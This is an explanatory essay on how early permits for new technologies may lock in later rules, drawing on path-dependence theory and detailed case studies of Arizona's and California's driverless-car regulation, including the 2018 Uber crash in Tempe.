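# Do the first permits for a new technology fix its later regulation? Driverless cars, drones and frontier AI

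## What a first permit decides and how it could bind later rules

A new technology is often in use before any general rule covers it. Governments then tend to let the first firms operate under a special permission, such as a test permit for a few cars, an exemption from an aviation rule or a governor's executive order, and write general rules later. How far the first permission shapes those rules is an open question, which arose with driverless cars and commercial drones and now arises with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

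Arizona's governor issued executive orders on driverless cars in 2015 and 2018, and they became statute in 2021. Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city that passed the country's first driverless-vehicle law in 2022, amended that law in 2026. These outcomes alone don't show that the Arizona orders constrained later lawmakers or that the Shenzhen law was flexible. A rule can last because it works well, because nobody looked at it again, or because too many people have come to depend on it. The first decision limits later choices only in the last case.

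### Permits, exemptions, waivers and pilots

A permit is official permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden or unregulated, usually with conditions attached. Exemptions and waivers are narrower because they let someone depart from a rule already in force. In US drone law, an exemption lifts aviation rules for a particular applicant, while a waiver lifts one listed provision of the small-drone rule. Operators have needed one or the other to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which means farther away than they can see it. A pilot scheme is a programme, limited in time or area, in which an authority issues several permits on similar terms in order to learn from them.

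The legal form of the decision affects how easy it is to undo. A new governor can revoke an executive order with a signature. Once a legislature has written the order into statute (codification), undoing it takes a majority vote. A sunset clause ends the rule or permit on a set date unless someone renews it.

Permits for cars also depend on a scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5, maintained by the engineering society SAE International. Up to Level 2, a human drives with assistance. A Level 3 system drives the car, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system drives without that human backup under set conditions, such as in a mapped district in fair weather, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. A Level 4 car may still carry a safety driver, a person whose job is to take over from the automated system. The level describes what the car is designed to do, whereas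 the safety driver is often a permit condition, which a regulator can drop without any change to the car.

Five features make permits from different places comparable. The table gives a loose and a strict version of each, as invented examples.

| Feature | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A governor or agency head acting alone | A regulator acting under a statute, after public comment |
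| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Any public road, any number of vehicles | Ten cars on named streets in daylight |
| What evidence comes first | The firm's own statement that the system is safe | Test records that an outside body has checked |
| Who answers for violations and harm | Nothing specific; courts apply ordinary law | The company, by name, with compulsory insurance |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Ordinary crash reports only | Fixed reporting deadlines and a power to suspend at once |

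Some features of a first permit can last while others change. A city may keep the same office in charge for ten years but rewrite the evidence requirement three times, so whether the permit lasted needs a separate answer for each feature. A feature has become a precedent when later decisions copy it or officials feel obliged to justify departing from it, whether or not the law requires anyone to follow it.

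### Why early choices can stick

The idea that an early choice can bind later ones came into economics through the study of technology. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) credit the economist W. Brian Arthur with the first detailed treatment, in the early 1980s. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody has a preference, but each driver does better on the side that most others use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, all the remaining drivers choose it too. An observer could not have predicted which side would win, the winning side need not be the better one, and small inducements to individual drivers will not reverse the result.

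Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally numerous kinds of adopter who arrive in random order. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types prefer B. An R-type's payoff is *a* + *r*·*n*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and *b* + *r*·*n*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B, where *a* is larger than *b* and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. If *r* is positive, each adoption makes the technology better for the next person, which economists call increasing returns. R-types then choose B once its lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. For example, if their natural preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adoption adds half a unit, they choose B when it leads by more than 20 adoptions. S-types choose A once its lead passes a matching threshold. The lead changes at random until it crosses one of these thresholds, after which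 both types choose the same technology and its lead only grows. If *r* is negative, as when dam sites run out and hydroelectric power becomes more expensive, a lead pushes newcomers towards the rival and the two technologies share the market.

The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), added that standard taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge the winning technology, and that rational expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse.

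The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which traced the keyboard layout to a typewriter from the 1870s whose type bars jammed. At the start of the 1880s, probably not many more than 5,000 machines in the United States had the layout, and rival designs soon removed the mechanical reason for it. Then typists learned to touch-type on QWERTY. David identified three reasons the industry then settled on it. Machines and typists' skills had to match; the system grew cheaper for everyone as more people used it; and typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change one cheaply. Manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 even the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY.

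Economists disagree about whether the world lost anything by settling on QWERTY. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their objection leaves David's account of how the layout spread largely intact, but it means that a standard's long survival, even with a plausible account of its accidental origins, does not prove that a better option lost.

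Nuclear reactors are a case closer to public regulation, because a government was the early customer. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, asked why light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, dominate the market although many considered other designs better. The US Navy had adopted light water for submarines and developed it heavily, so the design had a long head start when a civilian market appeared and was entrenched before its rivals were ready. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, lists regulatory reasons for such persistence alongside commercial and institutional ones, and argues that light water kept out designs that were both safer and cheaper. The evidence for that harm is much weaker than the evidence for the head start, because the rejected designs never built up a comparable operating record and nobody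 can say with confidence how they would have performed at scale.

### From technologies to rules

The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the argument to political institutions. He used "path dependence" in a strict sense taken from his colleague Margaret Levi: once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". The term is often used more loosely to mean only that earlier events influence later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson illustrates the strict sense with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. The proportion of red balls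 eventually settles at a level that depends mostly on the earliest draws.

Arthur had listed four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four, and Pierson agreed. People and organisations adapt to the rules they find, and each adaptation makes the rules harder to abandon. Pierson also argued that reversal should be harder in politics than in markets. Public bodies rarely face competitors that would replace them for poor performance, and it is hard to learn from results that have many causes. Politicians face the drawbacks of a change now, while a successor gets the benefits. The people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind opponents who may win the next election.

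Pierson's evidence comes from slow-moving things like party systems and mass-membership associations. Of 40 large American associations founded before 1900, 19 kept more than one per cent of the population as members for at least five decades. Permits for driverless cars and drones are much younger, and his point about weak competition and difficult learning applies less to them. A company can move its test fleet to a more permissive state, so regulators compete. A crash is also far easier to observe than the effects of a pension reform. Pierson allowed that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new system at once, as Britain did with the metric system, when switching takes little money or effort and the main difficulty is coordination.

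The British scholar David Collingridge had already stated a version of this problem for technology policy in 1980. Genus and Stirling (2018) quote his formulation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so; by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For permits, this means that officials set the terms when they know least about what the terms should be. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices whose errors they could later correct, and to manage entrenchment as it built up. A sunset clause on a permit is a modest way to apply this advice.

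Collingridge's dilemma is weaker in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags and then catches up, as it did with car exhaust. This happens most readily where the technology is new but the way it does damage is familiar, or where a few competent operators run the system and build precautions into it. The article counts civil aviation as a success of the second kind, and even civilian nuclear power, Collingridge's own leading example. Control is harder where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where its capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. A drone falling on someone is a familiar danger. General-purpose AI fits the description of diffuse and weakly defined capabilities rather well.

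### Accidents as occasions for change

If early rules gather support with time, something has to disrupt that process for them to change, and the usual candidate is an accident. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea to the work of John Kingdon, who described policy-making as separate streams that occasionally meet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should address. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and public mood. An accident can open a "window of opportunity" for a new rule, but it acts mainly on the problem stream. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, or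 the politics are unfavourable, the window can close without any change.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Thomas Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which worked to contain the issue rather than expand it. Birkland's book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters go beyond changing the debate and change policy. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did great and highly visible damage, and it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less concrete results, which Birkland attributed to its intangible effects and an already polarised debate.

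The oil-spill case also shows how easy it is to give an accident too much credit for a new law. Congress had been debating legislation for fourteen years, and the spill added urgency to a change that many people already wanted. When a permit revision follows a crash, the timing alone is weak evidence that the crash caused it, because in a busy industry almost every revision follows some crash. A revision counts as incident-driven only if dates and official reasons link it to a particular accident or failure. A draft that was circulating before the accident is evidence against that link, at least for the parts of the rule it already contained.

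### How a permit could come to bind

Together, these theories suggest a sequence that starts inside the agency. The official who writes the second permit will probably begin from the text of the first. The lawyers have already cleared it, the staff know how to check its conditions, and the agency would have to explain why a second applicant got different terms. These are Arthur's set-up costs and learning effects on a small scale. The precedent is still weak at this stage, because a determined new director could replace the text in a few months.

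Next, firms spend money relying on the permit's terms. They design sensors, depots, staffing and insurance around what the permit allows. Much of this spending, like the typists' training in David's story, cannot be recovered if the terms change. A company that has built cars without steering wheels has far more to lose from a new safety-driver requirement than one still testing converted saloons.

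The permit holders then have a reason to defend the terms and are better able to do so than their opponents. Pierson argued that small differences in political resources can widen when one side uses its position to shape the rules. Permit holders also own most of the operating data, so officials who want to know how the technology performs have to ask the firms that profit from it. But firms will also lobby to remove conditions they find expensive, so lobbying does not always preserve the original terms.

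A legislature may later write a practice into law because it worked. Firms and the sitting governor's allies may also want a statute because they fear what the next governor might do. Whatever the motive, more people must then agree to any change.

Other places may copy the text of a first permit. *Path dependence*, an article in the Economic History Association's online encyclopedia, uses railways to explain why this matters. A track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one. A driverless lorry that crosses a state border similarly benefits from one set of rules on both sides. Copying therefore makes the rules harder to abandon, both for the place that went first and for the places that copied it. If neighbours don't copy the first permit, or copy a rival model, its rules stay local.

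A permit may not go through every step, and the steps can come in a different order. For example, a legislature may write an executive order into statute while only a few firms depend on it.

### Three tests of lock-in

In regulation, an early rule set by a permit is locked in only if it passes three tests: it has persisted, a preferred alternative is available, and it has persisted because replacing it has become difficult or expensive.

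1. The feature persisted through at least one occasion on which officials could have changed it.
2. Leaving it had become costly, and the costs grew out of the early decision: investments made in reliance on it, staff trained to apply it, a statute that needs a vote to amend.
3. A preferred alternative was available and officials did not take it.

The third test matters most, and it answers the objection that Liebowitz and Margolis raised about QWERTY. According to Pierson, the two economists later argued that path dependence matters only where it is "remediable", meaning that a feasible improvement existed and people passed it over. Pierson thought this too strict for social scientists, most of whom want to know why things happened even if nobody could have done better, but it is a fair standard for judging a regulator. "Preferred" still needs a definition, because every rule has some critic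 who prefers an alternative. The best evidence is a concrete draft, bill or petition that the responsible officials, or their own expert staff, said they would choose if starting afresh.

Applied this way, the test will miss some real lock-in. Pierson points out that where power is very unequal, the weaker side may stop proposing alternatives because it expects to lose. The record then contains no rejected drafts, so the test can't distinguish a rule that opponents have given up challenging from one that everybody likes. Missing these cases seems better than counting every old rule as locked in.

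### The cost of waiting: an illustration

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, says that a switch pays only if the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. The example below applies this condition to invented numbers, ignoring discounting, to show how the second and third tests interact.

Suppose a better rule would bring a benefit of $4 million a year, and that the technology it governs will be obsolete ten years after the first permit. Rewriting the rule costs the agency $5 million, and each permit holder must spend $1 million to adapt. Officials revise the rule only if

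yearly benefit × remaining years > 5 + (1 × number of permit holders), in millions of dollars.

| Start of year | Permit holders | Years left | Benefit still to come ($m) | Switching cost ($m) | Revise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 36 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 32 | 15 | Yes |
| 4 | 18 | 7 | 28 | 23 | Yes |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 35 | No |
| 6 | 45 | 5 | 20 | 50 | No |
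| 7 | 65 | 4 | 16 | 70 | No |

The better rule brings the same benefit every year, but after year 4 it is no longer worth adopting. Collingridge's dilemma appears if officials underestimate that benefit at first. If they believe in year 1 that the new rule is worth only $0.5 million a year, they compare a total benefit of $5 million with a switching cost of $7 million and keep the old rule. If they learn the true figure from experience in year 5, it is too late to switch. Keeping the old rule is then sensible, and their mistake was the low estimate in year 1.

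An accident can change the decision by raising officials' estimate of what the better rule is worth. If a serious crash at the start of year 6 convinces them that it is worth $12 million a year, the remaining benefit becomes $60 million against a cost of $50 million, and they revise the rule. If the same crash happens a year later, the benefit is $48 million against a cost of $70 million, and they keep the old rule. The permit's terms can also change the result. If a sunset clause had led firms to expect new conditions and keep their equipment adaptable enough to cut the cost of change to $0.2 million each, revision would still be worthwhile in years 5 and 6.

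Real regulators do not add up gains and losses across different people, and they respond to whoever complains loudest, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower than the model's. The model also assumes that the new rule imposes a requirement on permit holders. When a revision instead removes a requirement, such as having a safety driver, permit holders have little to adapt and much to gain, and each new one adds to the pressure for change. By this reasoning, early permits should be much easier to loosen than to tighten.

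## Arizona: executive orders that became a statute

Two bills to set rules for driverless cars, introduced in Arizona's legislature in 2012 and 2013, both failed, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025), a presentation for the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT). Governor Doug Ducey then acted without the legislature, signing Executive Order 2015-09 on 25 August 2015. The order directed state agencies to support the testing and operation of driverless cars on public roads.

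### The 2015 order and Uber's arrival

The order set few conditions for companies, and they did not have to apply to anyone before they started. DeArman lists the conditions in *The Wild, Wild West*, a 2019 law review article. The car's operator had to work for the developer or have its authorisation, hold a US driving licence, and monitor the car closely enough to direct its movement if necessary. The owner had to show ADOT proof of financial responsibility, usually insurance. The order also created an oversight committee, whose job was to advise ADOT and help the technology advance, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*.

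This soon attracted Uber. In December 2016 Uber refused to get the test permit that California required, and California cancelled the registrations of the company's self-driving cars. Ducey invited Uber to Arizona in a public statement that contrasted his 2015 order with California's bureaucracy: "California may not want you, but we do." By March 2018 about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were based in Arizona, Automotive Fleet reported.

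The order also did not require the operator to sit in the car, which suited Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. In 2017 Waymo began running some cars around Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. Arizona officials did not have to make a new decision for Waymo to remove the safety drivers, a step that requires a separate permit in California.

### The order of March 2018

When Ducey issued Executive Order 2018-04 on 1 March 2018, Waymo was already running cars on public roads without a human behind the wheel, as an article reposted by the Rose Law Group, a law firm, pointed out at the time. The order's main effect was to attach conditions to this practice, although *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018) described the order as allowing it.

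A company running cars with nobody inside now had to send ADOT a written statement that its cars met federal vehicle safety standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements. The company also had to state that if the automated system failed, the car would reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by coming to a complete stop. This last requirement took the place of the 2015 order's requirement that a human be able to direct the car.

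*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, identifies two weaknesses in this arrangement. ADOT had no process for checking whether the statements were true, and a company that kept a person in the car did not have to send a statement. It only had to follow existing laws and regulations.

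The promise to meet federal standards was also weaker than it sounds, because no federal standard covered automated driving. Uber's test cars were ordinary Volvos with added equipment, and the NTSB found that the conversion did not violate any federal rule, so Uber could have signed that part of the statement truthfully.

The governor's office attributed the new order to the industry's growth. Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, said that only one or two companies had been very active in the state in 2015 and that several more now wanted to test there. No accident prompted the revision, and the fatal accident happened 17 days after it.

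### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, with a safety driver at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

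The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could have avoided the collision only by braking harder than Uber's design permitted. As designed, the system waited a second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber was relying on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had spent 34 per cent of the drive looking there, and had glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

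Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, and its braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them.

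The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and ADOT's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

### One company suspended

On 26 March, eight days after the crash, Ducey directed ADOT to suspend Uber's testing. In a letter to the company's chief executive, he said he expected every tester to put public safety first and called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet that expectation. Uber had already stopped testing in every city, so the suspension took no cars off the road, but Uber could no longer decide for itself when to resume. Waymo, Intel and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were also testing around Phoenix, and Ducey did not suspend their testing.

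Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, reacted differently. In July 2018 its transport department published guidance for testers, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's methods had significantly influenced it. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front seat or extra training for a single operator. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the department asked each for more information before approving a permit. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 under a Pennsylvania permit. It put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention with a camera, and drove at up to 25 mph.

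The crash led Pennsylvania to revise its policy, but Arizona, where it happened, did not do the same. Arizona's main institutional response was an October 2018 order that set up an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and recommend policy. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, any other company could still legally test in Arizona the same way Uber had on the night of the crash.

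The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that the state have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.

Nobody can say whether such a review would have saved Herzberg, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work. But a reviewer could have asked how Uber kept its safety drivers attentive, and poor oversight of those drivers was the weakness that mattered in this crash. Uber had cameras facing them but rarely checked the recordings.

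Arizona had not acted on the recommendations by March 2023, when NTSB (2023) listed both as open and awaiting a response. In August 2026, the NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still showed no closing date for either, though it showed closing dates for the Tempe recommendations to Uber and to the national association of motor vehicle administrators. By then the legislature had also passed a law on driverless cars that included neither measure.

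### From order to statute

That law was HB 2813 of 2021. The Arizona House of Representatives' bill summary, *HB 2813*, shows that only one member opposed it in committee, the House passed it 59 to 0 with one member not voting, and the Senate passed it 26 to 1 with three not voting. The timeline in ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* describes the law as "codifying much of" the 2018 order.

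The table compares the two, drawing mainly on a fact sheet from March 2021, the Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles*.

| Feature | Executive Order 2018-04 | HB 2813 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The governor sets the terms; ADOT receives statements and may add rules | The legislature sets the terms; only ADOT and the state's Department of Public Safety may apply or add rules, which must not be "unreasonable or unduly burdensome"; cities and counties may add none |
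| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Testing and operation on public roads, with or without a person inside | The same, with explicit provision for ride-hailing and commercial vehicles; cars that no human can drive need no mirrors, wipers or windscreens |
| What evidence comes first | For cars with nobody inside, the company's own statement, due within 60 days of the start of testing; otherwise none | For cars with no human driver, the same kind of statement and a plan for dealing with police, both required for operation; otherwise none |
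| Who answers for violations and harm | Ordinary traffic and insurance law | The automated system counts as the driver under traffic law, but a person responsible for the car may receive the citation; insurance still required |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Ordinary accident reports; suspension or revocation for breaking any applicable law | Accident duties rewritten for cars without drivers; suspension only through a set procedure with notice and a right to a hearing |

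The statute hardly changed the evidence requirement. Three years after the crash, a company could still put a car on the road with a safety driver and send the state nothing, and ADOT still accepted other companies' own assurances that their cars were safe. The 2018 order had already asked companies for a police plan, but the statute let ADOT order a company to stop operating if it failed to provide one.

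Under the new accident provisions, a car without a driver must stop at the scene of a collision, and its owner must give a name, address and registration number to the people involved. These provisions adapt duties that human drivers already had. Because they deal with what happens after a collision, they would not have made the Tempe crash less likely, and the Senate's fact sheet does not list that crash among the reasons for the bill.

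The power to withdraw permission changed most, and it became weaker. Under the earlier rules, the state would suspend or revoke permission if a company broke any applicable law, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary, *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*. Under the statute, ADOT must first have data or other evidence that a vehicle is probably "not in safe mechanical condition". It asks the company for information and, if it still finds the vehicle unsafe, gives notice of its intent to suspend, with reasons. The company can then certify that it has fixed the problem, or dispute the finding and ask for a hearing within 10 days. ADOT has up to 60 days to hold the hearing, and a court can review the result. The Arizona State Senate described this procedure as the only way ADOT may restrict an autonomous vehicle, though it doesn't cover heavy vehicles under motor carrier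 safety rules.

Ducey's suspension of Uber would be hard to repeat under this procedure. The governor acted by letter eight days after the crash, more than a year before the investigation ended. Under the statute, ADOT would have to argue that a car with a distracted safety driver and restricted braking software was in unsafe *mechanical* condition, and Uber could reply that it had corrected the fault. A court might read the phrase broadly, but the legislature still made the one strong measure that Arizona had used after a death slower and easier to contest.

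### Why the rules survived

One explanation is that officials blamed Uber and saw no fault in the rules. This fits the suspension well, because Ducey's letter addressed one company's conduct and the investigation later found failings specific to Uber, such as the decision to use a single operator. But it does not explain why the state still left its requirements unchanged after November 2019, when federal investigators found that its own oversight had contributed to the death.

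Ducey's 2016 statement shows that competition with California shaped the early policy. He kept the same outlook after the crash, saying in his January 2019 inaugural address, which DeArman quotes, that "government has gotten out of the way". But there is no direct evidence that fear of losing companies to California stopped Arizona from tightening its rules in 2018 or 2019. Requiring companies to apply for a permit was unlikely to drive the industry out of Arizona, although officials may have believed that it would. All six companies in Pennsylvania applied for a permit they did not legally need, and California had approved 62 permits for testing with a safety driver by January 2019.

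The companies already in the state had a clear interest in keeping the rules. About 600 autonomous cars were on Arizona's roads by March 2018, according to that month's executive order, and Waymo had built a service around driverless operation. The statute also gave companies terms they would likely want, including protection from city rules and a right to a hearing. This is consistent with the theory that permit holders defend and improve their terms. The companies probably influenced the bill, but its public record consists of votes and summaries, which do not show who asked for which clause.

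The best-supported explanation for the statute is that Arizona's politicians liked the rules. The House passed the bill with no votes against it, three years after a death that had drawn national attention. If legislators had felt trapped by Ducey's earlier orders, there would probably be some sign of it, such as a rival bill or a divided vote. *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane* (Norman, 2025), written for the Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group, also praised the state's minimal data reporting and the limits on ADOT's powers, and recommended the "Arizona Model" to other states. That is an advocate's opinion, so it is weaker evidence than the votes. The votes are limited evidence too, since politicians can be content with a rule partly because they learn how it works from the companies it favours.

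On this evidence, the Arizona rules persisted but do not pass all three tests of lock-in. Officials had at least two clear chances to change them, after the NTSB's report in 2019 and when they wrote the statute in 2021. The NTSB's recommendations gave them a concrete alternative. But there is no sign that they preferred it and held back because the existing rules were too hard to change. The rules have become harder to change since they were written into statute.

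### Since 2021

The regime has grown without much new law. As of December 2025, the last entry in ADOT's timeline was a 2022 act creating a category for small, slow vehicles that carry neither driver nor passengers. Norman counted 13 companies that had obtained the state's permission by March 2025. Norman also reported that Waymo's passengers had travelled more than 20 million miles in the Phoenix area by September 2024. In September 2025 Abruzzo listed four companies in the state: Waymo, Aurora, Gatik and Stack.

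The same presentation contains the clearest hint of dissatisfaction inside the state government. Abruzzo called metrics for data collection vital, and her plans included better data, reports from first responders and "possible codification of reporting requirements". Arizona has relied on ordinary accident reports since 2015, so codifying such requirements would add a duty that no earlier order or statute contained. In September 2025 this was still only an idea. If ADOT formally asked for it and the legislature refused because companies had built their operations around the current rules, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

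## California: staged permits from 2012 to August 2023

California began with a statute, SB 1298, three years before Arizona's first executive order. Companies were already testing automated cars on the state's roads, and according to the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2012), existing law did not require vehicles to have a human driver. SB 1298 therefore made companies ask permission for something they had been free to do.

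### A law written before the cars were ready

California's *SB 1298* (2012) let a company test self-driving cars on public roads under three conditions. Its own staff or contractors had to operate the car, a licensed driver had to sit in the driver's seat ready to take over, and the company needed $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. Any use beyond such testing needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the agency that registers vehicles and licenses drivers. The DMV had until 1 January 2015 to write the rules, which had to cover cars "with or without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle".

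Some observers thought the law should not provide for driverless operation until companies had extensive experience on the road. Legislators kept the provision but added safeguards. The DMV had to hold public hearings on any driverless rule, notify the legislature when a company applied, and wait at least 180 days after the application before letting an approval take effect. It could ask for more evidence or require a driver in the seat, but once a company had followed the rules and satisfied the DMV that its cars were safe, the DMV had to approve the application.

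The legislature thus settled who would decide but left most of the substance open, so it fixed few details that later experience could prove wrong. It did fix the insurance sum, which the DMV's 2018 rules kept unchanged. The Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* reports that a handful of other states copied California's laws nearly word for word.

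### From one permit to three

The DMV's testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted them in full. A company could pay $150 for a one-year permit covering up to 10 cars and 20 drivers. Each driver needed a nearly clean record and training from the company. The company first had to test the car under controlled conditions and reasonably conclude that it was safe. The DMV checked the application but did not test the car itself.

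Permit holders had ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death. Once a year they also had to report the miles driven and any "disengagements", occasions when the automated system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Uber refused to get this permit in 2016.

Rules for cars without drivers took longer. A DMV draft of December 2015 would have required a human driver at all times and barred cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Automotive Fleet reported that the next draft, in autumn 2016, dropped both restrictions. The DMV attributed the change to a new federal policy on automated vehicles and cited no accident.

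The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) describes two stricter options that the department rejected. One was to ban driverless testing, which the DMV rejected because the technology was advancing quickly and could help people get around. The other was to have an independent body put each car through a demonstration test. After two workshops, the DMV concluded that nobody could write pass-or-fail criteria that every tester would apply the same way. California, like Arizona, therefore relied heavily on what companies certified about their own cars, though it asked them to certify much more.

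The DMV filed the new rules on 26 February 2018. They created one permit for driverless testing and another for deployment, which is use by the public outside a test programme. Both depend on the car's operational design domain, meaning the area, roads, speeds, hours and weather the company designed the car for. The table draws on the 2014 rules, the DMV's 2018 *Order to Adopt* and, for deployment, its 2017 proposal.

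| | Testing with a safety driver (2014) | Driverless testing (2018) | Deployment (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conditions | Trained company driver in the seat; no fares (explicit from 2018) | Level 4 or 5 car; constant remote monitoring; a plan for police and firefighters; no fares | Car cannot drive itself outside its approved domain; the DMV allows fares |
| Evidence first | Trials in controlled conditions; the company judges the car safe | The same, plus certificates on the car and its remote operators | Test data from the intended domain, including collisions and their remedies; the company certifies that it is satisfied the car is safe |
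| Insurance | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Reports to the DMV | Collisions within ten days; disengagements yearly | The same | Copies of federal reports on safety defects |
| Length of permit | One year, then two from 2018 | Two years | No end date |

Reporting duties became lighter once cars were deployed, when the public had most contact with them. Companies had to report collisions to the state within ten days only for cars operating under a testing permit, so for deployed cars officials relied largely on crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

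The DMV could issue driverless permits from 2 April 2018, when 50 companies already had permits to test with a driver, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Elaine Herzberg died in Arizona two weeks earlier, but the California rules took effect on schedule.

All three permits excluded vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. SB 1298 contains no weight limit; the DMV added one in 2014 and extended it to deployment in 2018. The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) says that the department began allowing light trucks in 2019. By 2025 California was the only state that explicitly banned heavier automated vehicles, while companies were testing them in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. The DMV lifted the ban in April 2026. It could have done so at any time in the previous twelve years without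 asking the legislature, so the ban's legal form does not explain why it lasted.

### The first permit holders

Waymo received the first driverless testing permit in October 2018. The permit allowed testing in Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns in Silicon Valley, by day and night, in fog or light rain, and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph.

California issued its first deployment permit in December 2020 to Nuro, which builds small delivery vehicles. The permit allowed Nuro to charge for deliveries in parts of two counties south of San Francisco, but only in fair weather, at up to 25 mph, and on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

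Cruise and Waymo received deployment permits in September 2021. Cruise could run cars without safety drivers in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Waymo's permit covered a wider area and higher speeds but at first required a safety driver. By December 2022 the DMV had approved Waymo to run cars without safety drivers at all hours, throughout San Francisco and in part of the neighbouring county.

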